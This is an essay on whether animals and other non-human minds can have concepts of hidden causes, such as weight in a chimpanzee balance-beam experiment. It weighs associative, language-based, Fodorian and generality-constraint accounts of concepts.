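# Can a non-human mind have a concept of hidden causes? Criteria and evidence

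## What does it mean to have a concept of a hidden cause?

A hidden cause is a cause that an observer does not perceive when it perceives the effect. The cause may be out of sight at that moment, like an animal shaking a bush from inside, or impossible to see, like gravity. Adult humans think about such causes constantly. Philosophers have long asked whether any other kind of mind does, and comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, are still investigating the question. Some animals and some trained AI models behave as if they knew about causes they cannot observe, but researchers disagree about what would justify crediting them with a concept of those causes.

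One experiment shows the difficulty. In *Chimpanzees infer the location of a reward*, Hanus and Call (2008) tested chimpanzees using a balance beam with a closed cup at each end. The experimenter hid food in one cup and let go of the beam, so the cup with the food sank and the empty one rose. When the chimpanzees then chose between the cups, they picked the lower one more often than chance would predict, according to *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011).

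A chimpanzee that reaches for the cup that sinks may be following a rule to take whatever goes down. This rule could be inborn or left over from earlier experience, and it doesn't involve food. Or the chimpanzee may have learned to associate the movement with food, so that it expects something to eat when it sees a cup sink, much as a cat does when it hears a tin opener. Or it may think, in whatever form chimpanzees think, that the food's weight made the cup sink and that the food must therefore be in there. Only this last explanation involves weight, which the chimpanzee neither sees nor feels at the time, and only this one involves reasoning from an effect back to its cause.

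All three explanations predict that the chimpanzee will reach for the low cup, but they make different predictions in other situations. A chimpanzee with a bare movement rule should keep choosing the low cup even when it doesn't want the food inside, whereas one that expects food should lose interest. A chimpanzee that thinks about weight should have no preference for a cup that somebody has pushed down by hand, since the push already explains the movement. Hanus and Call included a condition of that sort, and the preference for the low cup disappeared. This counts against the simplest versions of the movement rule and the movement-food link, though a more complicated rule ("take the low cup unless a hand has touched the beam") would also fit the result.

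### Representation, concept and association

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and guides behaviour because it stands for that thing. The rings in a trunk correspond to the tree's age, but they are not representations for the tree because the tree does nothing with the correspondence. A representation can also be wrong. If the experimenter secretly empties the low cup, a chimpanzee that expects food there still has an internal state that stands for food in that cup and guides its reach.

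All three explanations involve representations. Even the movement rule needs some internal state that stands for the cup going down. So finding that chimpanzees have representations would do very little to settle which explanation is correct.

A concept is a representation that can be reused as part of many different thoughts. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who thinks that birds fly. This person uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use either one in other thoughts. Researchers disagree about what else a representation needs to count as a concept. According to the encyclopedia, the ability to sort things into categories is not enough. For example, an English speaker can hear the sounds "r" and "l" as different without having a representation of "r" to think with.

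Seed and colleagues point out that chimpanzees take account of their own weight when they climb, or they would fall out of trees all the time. They might do this through a fixed habit, such as staying off branches below a certain thickness. An internal state that only guides climbing is a poor candidate for a concept of weight, however well it does so. It would be a much better candidate if it also helped the chimpanzee find the food on the beam and guess which of two closed containers was full.

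A mind can have a concept of a hidden cause without knowing much about that cause. The encyclopedia distinguishes a concept from the information its owner has about the thing, which can be thin or even false. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in the muscles still has a concept of arthritis. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee could have a concept of weight while knowing nothing about mass and having some odd expectations about heavy things. Its mistakes on a weight task are therefore only weak evidence that it lacks the concept.

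The word "concept" also means different things in different disciplines. Animal researchers often use it to mean that an animal's responses generalise across a whole category, or that the animal can learn an abstract relation such as same and different. Philosophers and psychologists who work on concepts usually require something more, a representation that can be used in thinking.

Associative learning, the usual rival to causal thought, is learning that links events by how reliably they occur together, without representing why they do. A dog learns that a bell goes with food; a rat learns that pressing a lever does. *Information, certainty, and learning* (2026) lists three properties whose importance is widely accepted. Animals learn a link sooner when one event follows the other closely, and in fewer trials when long intervals separate the pairings. They also learn it better when the second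 event occurs reliably with the first and does not occur without it. This last property is contingency, and psychologists commonly measure it as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(food | cup sinks) − P(food | cup does not sink)

If sunken cups held food nine times in ten, and the others one time in ten, ΔP would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Now suppose the beam stays level and the experimenter puts a blue sticker on one of the cups. If nine in ten marked cups and one in ten unmarked cups hold food, ΔP is again 0.8. ΔP measures how well a cue predicts food, and a sticker can predict it as well as weight can.

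An animal can respond to contingency without calculating anything. The psychologist Robert Rescorla, who did much to show that contingency matters, suspected that animals use simple tricks to respond to it. *Classical Conditioning*, a 2018 review, concludes that a correlation can influence an organism that doesn't understand the correlation. Understanding what causes the correlation takes more than understanding the correlation itself.

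Still, the contrast between association and causal thought is less sharp than the textbook examples suggest. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Marta Halina discusses a powerful form of associative learning that, according to its proponents, almost all vertebrates have. On their account, an animal builds an internal model that predicts its next sensory inputs, and corrects the model when a prediction fails. Such models can contain states that represent unobserved quantities behind the sensory signals. If this counts as association, then showing that an animal learns only by association does not show that it fails to represent hidden causes. The link between movement and food on the beam is an association in the older, narrower sense, and contains no state that represents whatever lies behind the pairing.

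### What can be hidden

Causes can be hidden in quite different ways, and success with one kind is little evidence of success with another.

An object or agent that is out of sight is the least demanding kind of hidden cause to represent. *Rats distinguish between absence of events and lack of evidence* (2012) starts from studies of object permanence, in which an adult shows a child an object and then moves it behind a screen. The child can assume either that the object has ceased to exist or that it is temporarily out of sight. The child has already seen the object and could check its guess by looking behind the screen, so it only has to represent a familiar thing in a place it cannot currently see. If a familiar agent behind the screen makes something move, the child must also represent the agent as doing something.

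Weight and gravity are different, because removing a screen would not make them visible. Weight is a less clear case of a hidden cause, since a chimpanzee can feel how heavy a thing is by picking it up. Its thought about the low cup might therefore draw on a memory of how heavy things feel in the hand. Gravity can't be felt in this way, so a thinker could form a concept of it only as whatever falling fruit, tipping beams and tired arms have in common.

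Mental states can be hidden causes too. *Perspective-taking and Theory of Mind in Great Apes* (Gretscher, 2017) describes a "theory of mind" as the understanding that unobservable psychological states drive one's own and others' behavior. A chimpanzee cannot see or touch another chimpanzee's knowledge of where the food is, so it has to go by what the other chimpanzee does and where it looks. But the observer may have such states itself, which could give it a source of insight that it lacks with gravity.

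A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a learner or a statistical model uses to explain what it observes. The rat study gives the example of a dog that has learned that food follows a tone. One day the tone sounds and no food appears. Perhaps the world has changed, or perhaps it has not and the dog somehow missed the food. The dog could not settle the question by looking at any single thing. To keep track of it, the dog would need an internal state for something like "whether the arrangement still holds", and its only evidence would be the sequence of tones and meals. Unlike an object behind a screen, a latent variable may correspond to no single thing in the world, even if including it improves a model's predictions.

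In one sense, even a visible cause is partly hidden. Blaisdell and Waldmann (2011) recount that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume looked for causal power in what he observed and found only events that followed one another in space and time. When one billiard ball strikes another and the other rolls away, we can see both balls, but we can't see the first making the second move. If Hume was right, a chimpanzee at the beam has to supply for itself both the weight of the food and the fact that this weight *made* the cup go down.

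### Tracking a causal relation and representing it as causal

An animal can respond to a causal relation without representing it as causal. Seed and colleagues give the example of animals that search under fruit trees when the wind blows. The wind does bring the fruit down, but an animal could acquire the habit simply because gusts and fallen fruit come close together in time. It would not have to represent the wind as making the fruit fall.

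An animal that represents the wind as shaking the branches, and the shaking as loosening the fruit, should behave differently from one that merely links wind with fruit. If a monkey shakes the branches on a windless day, only the first animal has a reason to go and look for fruit. It should also treat the relation between wind and branches as one-way, since wind shakes branches but shaking branches does not cause wind.

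Seed and colleagues test whether animals represent causal relations by comparing situations that look very similar. In one, a cue goes with food for a causal reason. In the other, the pairing is arbitrary. An animal that treats the two alike gives no sign of representing the causal relation as such. If it treats them differently, it must be sensitive to something besides the cue's appearance. How much the animal must understand to do this is contested, partly because some theories of causation emphasise the difference a cause makes, while others emphasise a force or process that connects it to its effect.

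They also describe different levels at which an animal can understand the same visible object. Their example is a box with a trap that catches food if the animal moves the food the wrong way. An animal with what they call perceptual knowledge sees the trap as a horizontal line to avoid. With structural knowledge, it understands the trap as a solid barrier, which would stop the food whatever the barrier's colour and which the animal could also find by touch in the dark. Symbolic knowledge would allow an arbitrary mark, such as a blue line on a cover, to stand for a barrier underneath. An animal at the structural level represents a property that explains what the trap does, whereas one at the perceptual level only tracks what it does.

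An animal can represent weight as the cause of the cup's sinking without having the general idea that unseen things cause seen ones. A mind could also have the general idea without a concept of the particular cause. A driver whose car will not start may be sure that something is wrong under the bonnet without having a concept of any part that could be at fault. Conversely, a chimpanzee might reason well about weight on beams, branches and bottles but never treat a strange noise or a sudden illness as the effect of something it has not seen.

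A thinker seems to need a higher-order relational representation to have the general idea of a hidden cause. Such a representation captures the role that things play in a structure, and it applies to cases that look nothing alike. The food's weight plays the role of unseen cause when the beam tips, and a virus plays it when somebody has a fever. Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, the sceptics whom Seed and colleagues set out to answer, hold that only humans reinterpret what they perceive in terms of such roles. They could be right even if chimpanzees were excellent judges of weight. Evidence that an animal has the general idea would have to come from hidden causes of a kind it had never dealt with before.

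### What a concept requires and what the evidence shows

Whether a chimpanzee has a concept of weight as a hidden cause depends on what a concept requires and on what the experiments show. These two questions are easy to confuse because an experimenter can't design a test without assuming some answer to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) gives empathy as an example. Some scientists credit a species with empathy once they find that its members catch one another's emotions, but this presupposes one of several philosophical accounts of empathy.

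Accounts of what it means to have a concept differ widely. In *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, Newen and Bartels (2007) complained that the debate had no agreed criteria and proposed their own, by which grey parrots and apes use conceptual representations. According to the Stanford entry, Elisabeth Camp also credits some animals with concepts, because they can recombine their representations systematically and use them without an immediate stimulus. The philosopher Jacob Beck thinks the evidence shows animals thinking without concepts. Philosophers disagree even about animals that talk. Robert Brandom likens parrots to thermostats, a view that *What Frege asked Alex the Parrot* (2020) opposes.

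Even if the experiments on weight produced results that everyone accepted, researchers could still disagree about whether chimpanzees have a concept of weight. They might all agree that chimpanzees represent the weight of unseen food, represent it as what makes the cup sink, and use the same representation in climbing and in choosing containers. They might also agree that chimpanzees cannot talk about weight and never think about it unless a heavy or light object is in view. A researcher who uses "concept" to mean a response that generalises across a category would say that chimpanzees have one. A researcher who shares Camp's demand for thought without a prompt would hesitate, and one who ties concepts to language would say no. Another beam experiment would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what "concept" means rather than about chimpanzees.

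Seed and colleagues defend apes and some members of the crow family against the sceptics, and credit these animals with structural knowledge of things like solidity and weight. But they call the contents of that knowledge "proto-concepts" and reserve "concepts" for the symbolic level. A reader with a less demanding definition could accept all their results and call those contents concepts.

Researchers also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. According to the Stanford entry, comparative psychologists usually treat associative learning as the default and credit an animal with causal understanding only when association cannot account for its behaviour. Halina objects that association is itself a substantive claim about what produces the behaviour, and should not be favoured over other explanations unless it explains the results better. Her objection seems right, but it doesn't settle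 what having a concept requires. If a concept requires language, for instance, then no chimpanzee tested with a balance beam has ever had one, whichever explanation of its behaviour is correct.

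## Does a concept require language?

René Descartes held that animals do not speak because they have no thoughts to express. He regarded speech as the outward sign of thought that already existed. Some twentieth-century philosophers went further and argued that no creature can have thoughts without a language.

### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, begins his case for this view by separating concepts from the ability to tell things apart. An earthworm tells dry from moist, and a sunflower responds to day and night. If that were enough for a concept, both would have concepts, which Davidson thinks nobody should accept. They cannot make a mistake by their own standards. When an earthworm eats poison, the poison has triggered its eating, but the earthworm has not mistaken the poison for food.

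Octopuses make the problem harder, since trainers can teach them to respond differently to the letters V and W. Suppose a trained octopus goes to the V when the trainers wanted the W. They call this an error, but the choice fits some rule, and nothing so far shows that the octopus was trying to follow the trainers' rule.

Davidson's main argument then runs as follows:

1. A creature has a concept only if it can use the concept in beliefs and other judgments.
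2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.

It follows that a creature without language has no concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* separately discusses two of Davidson's supporting arguments, both of which concern what an animal's belief could be about.

One of Davidson's arguments concerns how finely we distinguish beliefs. A dog barks up a tree, and we say it believes that the cat is in the tree. We could equally say it believes that the small furry thing is in the tallest object in the yard. In a person these would be different beliefs, and we could find out which one the person had by asking. Davidson thought that nothing settles which one the dog has. David Armstrong replied that when we report the dog's belief, we usually use our own words to pick out the cat and the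 tree, and leave open how the dog thinks of them.

The other supporting argument, from holism, is meant to block that reply. According to holism, a belief gets its content from its place in a network of other beliefs. Somebody who wonders whether something is a black snake must already believe that snakes are animals, that they have no feet, and that they are smaller than mountains. There is no fixed list, but without many beliefs of this sort, the thought would not be about a snake. A chimpanzee's belief that the food's weight made the cup sink would also depend on other beliefs, perhaps that heavy things are hard to lift and that food keeps its weight when moved. Davidson doubted that anything except speech could give us adequate grounds for attributing such a network of beliefs to an animal.

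Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore reject holism. No two people share all their background beliefs about snakes, so holism seems to imply that no two people ever have the same belief about snakes. Davidson answers that people can understand each other if their beliefs are similar enough. He compares a set of beliefs to a spider's web, in which a change of tension at one point moves many others, though adjustments elsewhere can put most of them back. This answer makes holism more believable, but it also weakens the holist case against animals having concepts. If beliefs only need to be similar enough, a chimpanzee with a few dozen connected expectations about heavy things might be similar enough to us on that subject.

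Davidson uses surprise to argue that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find nothing. To be surprised, rather than merely startled, I have to notice that my belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, so I must have the concept of belief. Davidson also argues that a creature that could never be surprised in this way would have no beliefs.

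Peter Carruthers, Michael Tye and John Searle deny this premise. They agree that beliefs must be open to revision when the evidence changes, but they think a creature can revise a belief without knowing that it has one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers describes how such a creature could be surprised. A mechanism in its head receives two contents, *there is a coin in the pocket* and *there is no coin in the pocket*, and reacts to the conflict between them. The creature's eyes widen, it becomes more alert and it turns its attention to the pocket. Nothing in this process represents the earlier belief *as a belief*. A chimpanzee that lifted the low cup and found it empty could be surprised in the same way.

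Carruthers's mechanism seems to me enough for changing one's mind. It does not give the chimpanzee the thought "I was wrong", and Davidson would say that without that thought the chimpanzee never had a belief. But that is the premise Davidson set out to defend, and the coin example supports it only for people who already have the thought.

The claim that the concept of belief requires language has the least support. Having the concept of belief means knowing that a belief can be true or false, which requires the idea that things are a certain way regardless of what anyone thinks. Davidson suggests that a creature can get this idea of an objective world only if it and another creature respond to the same thing and to each other. He calls this triangulation, and compares it to the way surveyors find the distance of a hilltop by sighting it from two places. In his example, two individuals each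 hide behind a tree whenever they see a lion. One day, in poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as he would to a gazelle. Their reactions no longer match, which makes possible the idea that one of them is wrong.

Davidson says that this scene is necessary for the idea of error but not sufficient. He thought that language had to supply the rest, but admitted that he did not know how to prove it. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, points out that Davidson also uses triangulation to explain how a thought comes to be about one cause rather than another. The two uses should be assessed separately, because a second creature might help to fix what a thought is about without giving anyone the idea of truth.

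Robert Lurz denies that the concept of belief requires language. He argues that Davidson's supporting arguments show at most that we are never *justified* in attributing beliefs to animals without language. Yet we do so all the time, based on their behavior. If we can do this, rightly or wrongly, a chimpanzee could in principle attribute beliefs to another chimpanzee in the same way, and triangulation requires nothing more. Adina Roskies argues that at least one of Davidson's premises fails however we understand "the concept of belief". If having the concept means fully understanding that others can have false beliefs, small children seem to have beliefs before they have the concept. If it means something less demanding, some animals may have the concept too.

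### The parrot that says "red"

Davidson counted the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars as an ally, but Sellars and his follower Robert Brandom argue for the language requirement on different grounds. A parrot might say "red" whenever somebody shows it something red, and at no other time. It would be as reliable as any person with good eyesight, but Brandom denies that it would have the concept of red, because it wouldn't know what follows from a thing's being red. A person who says that a ball is red is committed to its being coloured, cannot consistently say that it is green all over, and would accept "it's scarlet" as a reason for calling it red. The parrot's use of the word has no such connections to other claims. On this view, called inferentialism, the content of a concept consists in what counts as a reason for applying it and what applying it commits one to.

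Inferentialism suits hidden causes fairly well, because a thinker has to infer them from something else. A parrot can respond directly to red things, but nobody can respond directly to the weight of food in a closed cup on a distant beam. Even Davidson, who ties perceptual concepts to what typically causes them, holds that theoretical concepts get much of their substance from evidence, meaning the degree to which one belief supports another. A creature without such connections between beliefs might have something like a concept of red, but it is hard to see how it could have a concept of gravity.

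The parrot has the word but lacks the concept, which shows that a word is not enough for a concept, but not that it is necessary. To argue that concepts require language, Brandom relies on a further claim about inference. To infer, in his sense, is to take on a commitment that others can challenge and that one can defend by giving reasons, as people do in conversation. A chimpanzee may pass from "that cup sank" to "the food is in that cup", but nobody can ask it why. Others may think of inference as a process within one head, and there is some experimental evidence that animals carry out such processes. Someone who holds this view can accept everything Brandom says about the parrot and still credit the chimpanzee with a concept.

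Erik Nelson's *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities* uses Sellars's own ideas to argue that concepts do not require language. Sellars distinguished concepts from what he called picturing, in which an animal's internal states match its surroundings much as a map does. Picturing can guide an animal well without any concepts, but on Nelson's reading, awareness of abstract relations requires them. Nelson therefore proposes relational matching as a task that an animal could not solve by picturing. The animal sees a pair of identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, although the two identical pairs have no shape in common. Crows and amazon parrots have succeeded at this task, and Nelson concludes that they have the concepts of same and different.

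A sceptic can reply that the birds may be responding to how varied a display looks, which would not require a grasp of sameness. Nelson's argument still changes the dispute, because Sellars held that awareness of abstract relations is always a matter of language. If crows have such awareness, Sellars was wrong on this point, though he may still have been right about what concepts are for.

### Fodor's alternative

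For Davidson and Brandom, having a concept means having an ability, either to recognise error or to give and weigh reasons. Jerry Fodor thought it was wrong to start from abilities. For him, a concept is a mental representation. Having the concept of weight means having a representation that stands for weight, which does not entail any particular ability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) calls concepts the building blocks of thoughts, and Fodor took the phrase more or less literally. On his view, a dog that believes the cat is up the tree has a brain state with parts that stand for the cat, the tree and the relation between them. Fodor called this inner system of symbols the language of thought. Nobody speaks it, so an animal could have one without ever talking. Fodor thought we have reason to suppose that animals do have one, because we predict their behavior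 quite successfully by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Other evidence could outweigh this, and one objection is that an animal's representations may not recombine as freely as the parts of a sentence.

One of Fodor's arguments against defining concepts by abilities uses an example from geometry. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles, so people who sort figures by number of sides will produce the same piles as people who sort them by number of angles. But having three sides and having three angles are different concepts, so the ability to sort can't distinguish them. An inferentialist will say that the concepts differ in the inferences that belong to them. The inferentialist must then say which inferences those are, and Davidson himself denies that there is a firm line between the beliefs that define a concept and those that merely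 happen to go with it. Fodor's view avoids this question, and it easily allows for people who have a concept while being badly wrong about the thing.

The view that concepts are inner items has to explain what makes an item stand for one thing rather than another. Fodor's answer was roughly that an item stands for weight if weight reliably activates it. But weight is only one link in the chain of causes that activates the item. Davidson notes that when someone sees a lion and comes to believe that a lion is present, the causes of the belief include the lion, the light from the lion and the stimulation of the eyes. A causal theory must explain why the belief is about the lion and not the light. The problem is worse for hidden causes. The food's weight moves the beam, the beam moves the cup, and the cup's movement changes the light that reaches the chimpanzee. An inner state at the end of this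 chain might stand for weight, or only for a sinking cup.

Davidson's remedy, a second creature that responds to the same thing, does not help much here, because when two chimpanzees watch the beam, the sinking cup and the weight are both common causes of their responses. Fodor instead asked which connection depends on which. The state stands for weight if sinking cups activate it only because weight does, and weight would still activate it if sinking cups did not. This condition is clear enough, but finding out whether a chimpanzee meets it would require looking at what the chimpanzee can do when the usual signs of weight are missing. On Fodor's view, abilities may be no part of what a concept is, but they are still the evidence that an animal has one.

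### Abilities without words

Hans-Johann Glock defends a position between Fodor's and Davidson's, on which concepts are abilities but not essentially linguistic ones. In a paper also called *Animal Minds*, he argues against lingualism, his term for the doctrine that animals cannot have beliefs, desires or intentions because the very idea of such states involves a public language such as English. He does not replace public language with an inner one. He agrees with Davidson that it makes no sense to credit a creature with thoughts it could never show, but points out that speech is not the only way to show them. A dog can show by its actions that it thinks the cat is up the tree, but not that it expects a visitor next Wednesday.

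Glock also doesn't count every response to a difference as the use of a concept. An animal classifies things only if it does more than react to them and could get its choice wrong. These requirements exclude the earthworm. They also suggest that whether a concept of a hidden cause requires language may depend on the cause. A chimpanzee could show in several ways that it takes one closed container to be heavier than another. It is much less clear what wordless behaviour would show that it thought of gravity as whatever makes both fruit and rain fall.

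Another reply on behalf of animals concerns how children acquire concepts. If concepts require language, a child without any language has none, and must acquire its first ones by learning words. A child that just made the noise "heavy" when it strained to lift something would be in the position of Brandom's parrot. To learn "heavy" as a word, the child has to grasp something about when the word is correct and what follows from it. On the strict view, that already takes concepts, and if holism is true, it takes a whole set of them. So the child would need concepts to learn the language that is supposed to give it concepts. Nelson (2024), in *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, concludes that theories of this kind cannot explain how anyone acquires a concept.

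Davidson says that thought develops by degrees, along a continuum, and that there is little point in deciding exactly where it begins. He adds that someone learning a new word has to accept the teacher's first examples as correct, even when they are not, because those examples give the word its content. *The Nonconceptual in Concept Acquisition* (García Rodríguez, 2007) examines the related suggestion that the states of a child who cannot yet speak have content without involving concepts.

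Nelson thinks the solution to this difficulty also removes the reason for requiring language. Whatever a child has before it speaks must be good enough to let it learn what words mean, and if something that good can exist without language, an animal might have it too. A defender of the strict view can consistently reply that these early states only prepare the child for concepts, which it later acquires and the animal does not. But the child's later development does not change what is in its head now, and states that let it work out the meaning of "heavy" already do much of what we would expect a concept of heaviness to do.

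### Is the dispute verbal?

The two sides may disagree only about how to use the word "concept". Davidson writes of reserving it for creatures that can make mistakes by their own standards, and he calls the looser usage a "terminological mistake". In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stephen Stich (1979) came to a similar conclusion about belief. He argued that the question of whether animals have beliefs is moot because it is doubtful whether our concept of belief properly applies to them, not because we know too little about animal psychology.

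This would explain why the experiments have had little effect on the argument. Kristin Andrews, a philosopher of animal cognition, says that empirical research falsifies Davidson's claims. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, replies that Davidson already accepts most of what the research shows, including that animals make fine distinctions and learn from their failures, but denies that this amounts to having concepts. *No Speech, Never Mind!* similarly complains that researchers on animal behaviour have refuted Davidson's conclusions without addressing his argument for them, though it then uses their findings against that argument.

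If the two sides differ only in how they use the word "concept", both can be right, just as a cook can deny that a tomato is a fruit without contradicting a botanist. When strict theorists say that chimpanzees have no concepts, they mean that chimpanzees cannot take part in giving and asking for reasons. Lenient theorists credit chimpanzees with concepts in the sense of reusable representations, or abilities to classify.

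This settlement runs into trouble because lenient theorists generally want to explain what animals do. They might say that the chimpanzee reached for the low cup because it wanted the food and thought that the food's weight had made the cup sink. This explains the reaching by giving the chimpanzee a reason, as we would for a person. Davidson would allow us to talk this way for want of anything better, but he would deny that the explanation is literally true of a creature without language. So the two sides disagree about why the chimpanzee reached, and no choice of words will make them both right. To avoid this disagreement, lenient theorists would have to claim much less for animal concepts, perhaps only that they account for reliable sorting, and few would accept so weak a claim.

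*The Argument for Concept Splitting from Language* also starts from explanation, but proposes recognising two kinds of concept, an idea worked out with Sam Scott. Creatures that can master a language are much cleverer than those that cannot, perhaps because their representations have more expressive and inferential power. A physicist and a chimpanzee could then each have a concept of weight, but the physicist's would explain a great deal that the chimpanzee's would not, such as the ability to work out what a banana would weigh on the moon.

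This division is sensible, provided the chimpanzee's kind of concept also explains something. If a state guided the chimpanzee only on balance beams, it would add nothing to a description of how chimpanzees behave around them. But a state that worked together with other things the chimpanzee knew would help explain its behavior, even if the chimpanzee could never put it into words.

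## Must concepts recombine freely?

The philosopher Gareth Evans set a demanding standard for how widely concepts must combine, called the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that b is F, for every object b they can think about. Beck (2011), in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, combines these two requirements by saying that a creature that can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F.

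Someone who can think that John is tall and that the dog is hungry can therefore also think that John is hungry and that the dog is tall. They don't have to believe either of these. Philosophers usually limit the constraint to combinations that make sense, so it doesn't require anyone to be able to think that the number seven is hungry.

Take a chimpanzee that has representations of three objects (a nut, a stone and a log) and of four properties (heavy, wet, edible and out of sight). Three times four is twelve, so the constraint requires the chimpanzee to be capable of twelve thoughts. Suppose that years of observation give evidence of only eight:

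| | heavy | wet | edible | out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nut | no sign | yes | yes | yes |
| stone | yes | yes | no sign | yes |
| log | yes | yes | no sign | no sign |

A mind that builds its thoughts from parts needs only seven parts to produce all twelve thoughts. With 20 objects and 30 properties, it would get 600 thoughts from 50 parts. If it discovered that the stone was hot, it could at once wonder whether the nut and the log were hot too. A mind that stored each thought whole would need twelve separate states, and would have to acquire the thoughts that the nut is hot and that the log is hot separately. It would normally have gaps in its table, while gaps in the table of a mind that builds thoughts from parts would need an explanation.

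Some of the gaps are easy to explain. The constraint concerns what the chimpanzee *can* think, but observers only find out what it does think. It has no use for the thought that a stone is edible, and if it had the thought, it would probably do nothing to reveal it. The log may never have been out of sight, because nobody has moved it. If somebody dragged it behind a wall and the chimpanzee went looking for it, that would fill the gap.

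The chimpanzee's apparent inability to think of a nut as heavy is more informative. Suppose an experimenter fills some nuts with lead and lets the chimpanzee lift them, but it goes on treating them as light. Observers might have mislabelled as "heavy" a representation that means something like "big thing that is hard to shift", which doesn't apply to nuts. If so, this isn't a case of a concept of heaviness failing to combine with nuts. Many apparent failures of the constraint can be explained in a similar way, so the constraint is hard to use as a test.

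The generality constraint may also be too strong. *The generality of particular thought* argues against Evans's version and for a weaker one. *Varieties of the generality constraint* points out that Evans introduced the constraint as one on theories of human thought. Other philosophers later applied it to animals.

### Honeybees and pigeons

Peter Carruthers thinks that even insects meet any version of the generality constraint worth defending. In *Invertebrate Minds* he sets out the demanding version, on which a creature with the concepts F, G, a and b must be able to think every possible combination of them. In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009), he rejects some versions as ill-motivated and argues that the others support the claim that invertebrates have concepts.

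Carruthers holds that concepts are the building blocks of thought, so clever behavior alone does not show that an insect has one. He applies this requirement to the Australian digger wasp. The female builds a tower above the hole where she lays her eggs, then adds a bell to protect them from a parasitic wasp. She measures the tower against her own body and starts the bell once the tower is three body lengths high. If this measure only switches her from building the tower to building the bell, it is not a building block of thought, and she has no concept of that length.

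Honeybees are a better case. A scout that has found food returns to the hive and dances. The further away the food is, the longer each straight run of the dance lasts, and the run's angle to the vertical matches the food's direction relative to the sun. Bees that follow the dance can then find the food. Carruthers, who had already argued in *On Being Simple Minded* that ants and bees have minds, credits bees with thinking, for example, that the nectar is 200 metres north of the hive, or that the hive is 400 metres south of the nectar. Two distances, two directions and two possible starting points give eight thoughts of this form.

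Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, replies that bees do not satisfy the constraint. He adds that Carruthers's account also fails on the individuation of concepts, or what makes a concept the one it is rather than another.

Whether bees pass depends on how much recombination we demand. If all of a mind's concepts must combine with one another, bees almost certainly fail, because their known combinations all concern where things are. People can combine their concepts far more freely, but Carruthers is not very impressed by this. He thinks distinctively human thinking contains "faux-thoughts" by comparison with the thinking we share with other animals. If each representation need only combine with a few others, bees pass, but this is a small achievement, because a chimpanzee whose representation of weight combines only with those of cups and branches also passes.

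Jacob Beck accepts the constraint and argues that some animal representations fail it because of how brains represent amounts. Many animals, including pigeons, have analogue magnitude states, which represent sizes or amounts approximately, somewhat as the height of the liquid in a thermometer represents temperature. An animal that relies on these states can tell two amounts apart only if the ratio between them is large enough.

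Suppose a pigeon can tell which of two amounts is smaller only when the larger is at least 1.25 times the smaller. It can represent 8 pecks as fewer than 12, a ratio of 1.5, and 9 pecks as fewer than 13, a ratio of about 1.44. So it seems able to represent 8, 9 and one amount being smaller than another. But it cannot combine these representations to represent 8 pecks as fewer than 9, because that ratio is only 1.125.

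Beck concludes that such states are not conceptual, even though animals use them in cognition as well as perception. He also concludes that whether a mental state is conceptual is largely an empirical matter, which depends on the structure of the neural representations underlying it.

*Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* defends the pigeon much as one might defend the chimpanzee with the leaded nuts. Perhaps the pigeon has no representation of exactly 8 or exactly 9, only "numerical-ish" concepts of rough amounts. If one rough concept covers both 8 and 9, the pigeon lacks the parts of the thought it fails to form, so its states could still meet the constraint. Clarke (2023) also resists the contrast between analogue and structured representations, arguing that analogue representations can be built from parts.

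Weight comes in amounts too, so Beck's argument may apply to the chimpanzee at the balance beam. But most people cannot feel the difference between 100 grams and 101, and nobody denies that they have a concept of weight. At most, the argument shows that an animal's states for *particular* weights are not conceptual. The chimpanzee might still have a representation of heaviness that it can combine with those of cups, branches and nuts.

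### Thoughts that need a prompt

Two animals could be capable of the same twelve thoughts but differ in when they can have them. One might have to see water on a stone to think that the stone is wet. The other might think so while lying in its nest at night. The American philosopher Elisabeth Camp calls the first animal's ability causal-counterfactual recombination and the second's full-blown recombination. She calls an animal limited to the first kind a "passive reactor". It can think only about what present stimuli more or less directly indicate, or about what would satisfy a present need such as hunger.

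The term "causal-counterfactual" is misleading. It means that the right stimulus *would cause* the animal to have the thought, not that the animal can reason about causes or about what would have happened if things had been different. A very simple creature could recombine its representations in this way without ever considering an alternative to what is in front of it.

Full-blown recombination requires stimulus-independence, the ability to use a representation when nothing the thinker is perceiving prompts it. Camp thinks that humans come close to full-blown recombination and that many other animals have only the causal-counterfactual kind. She places animals that can reason about means and ends in between. Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, divides each of Camp's two kinds in two. She bases these divisions on how closely an animal's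 thoughts depend on its present stimuli and past experience, and they have little to do with how many concepts it can combine.

In *narrow causal-counterfactual* recombination, an animal can think that a is F only while it perceives signs that a is F here and now. Danón's example is the nest defence of two shorebirds, the American avocet and the black-necked stilt. Gulls eat eggs and herons eat chicks, and parents with eggs are more aggressive towards gulls, and less aggressive towards herons, than parents with chicks are. Birds that have lost their nests or broods don't react to predators at all. Danón suggests that the birds represent different kinds of predator and attribute different dangers to them. As far as anyone knows, they do so only when a predator is present. It is less certain that they recombine concepts, because a bird could behave this way by having a separate response for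 each pairing of predator with eggs or chicks.

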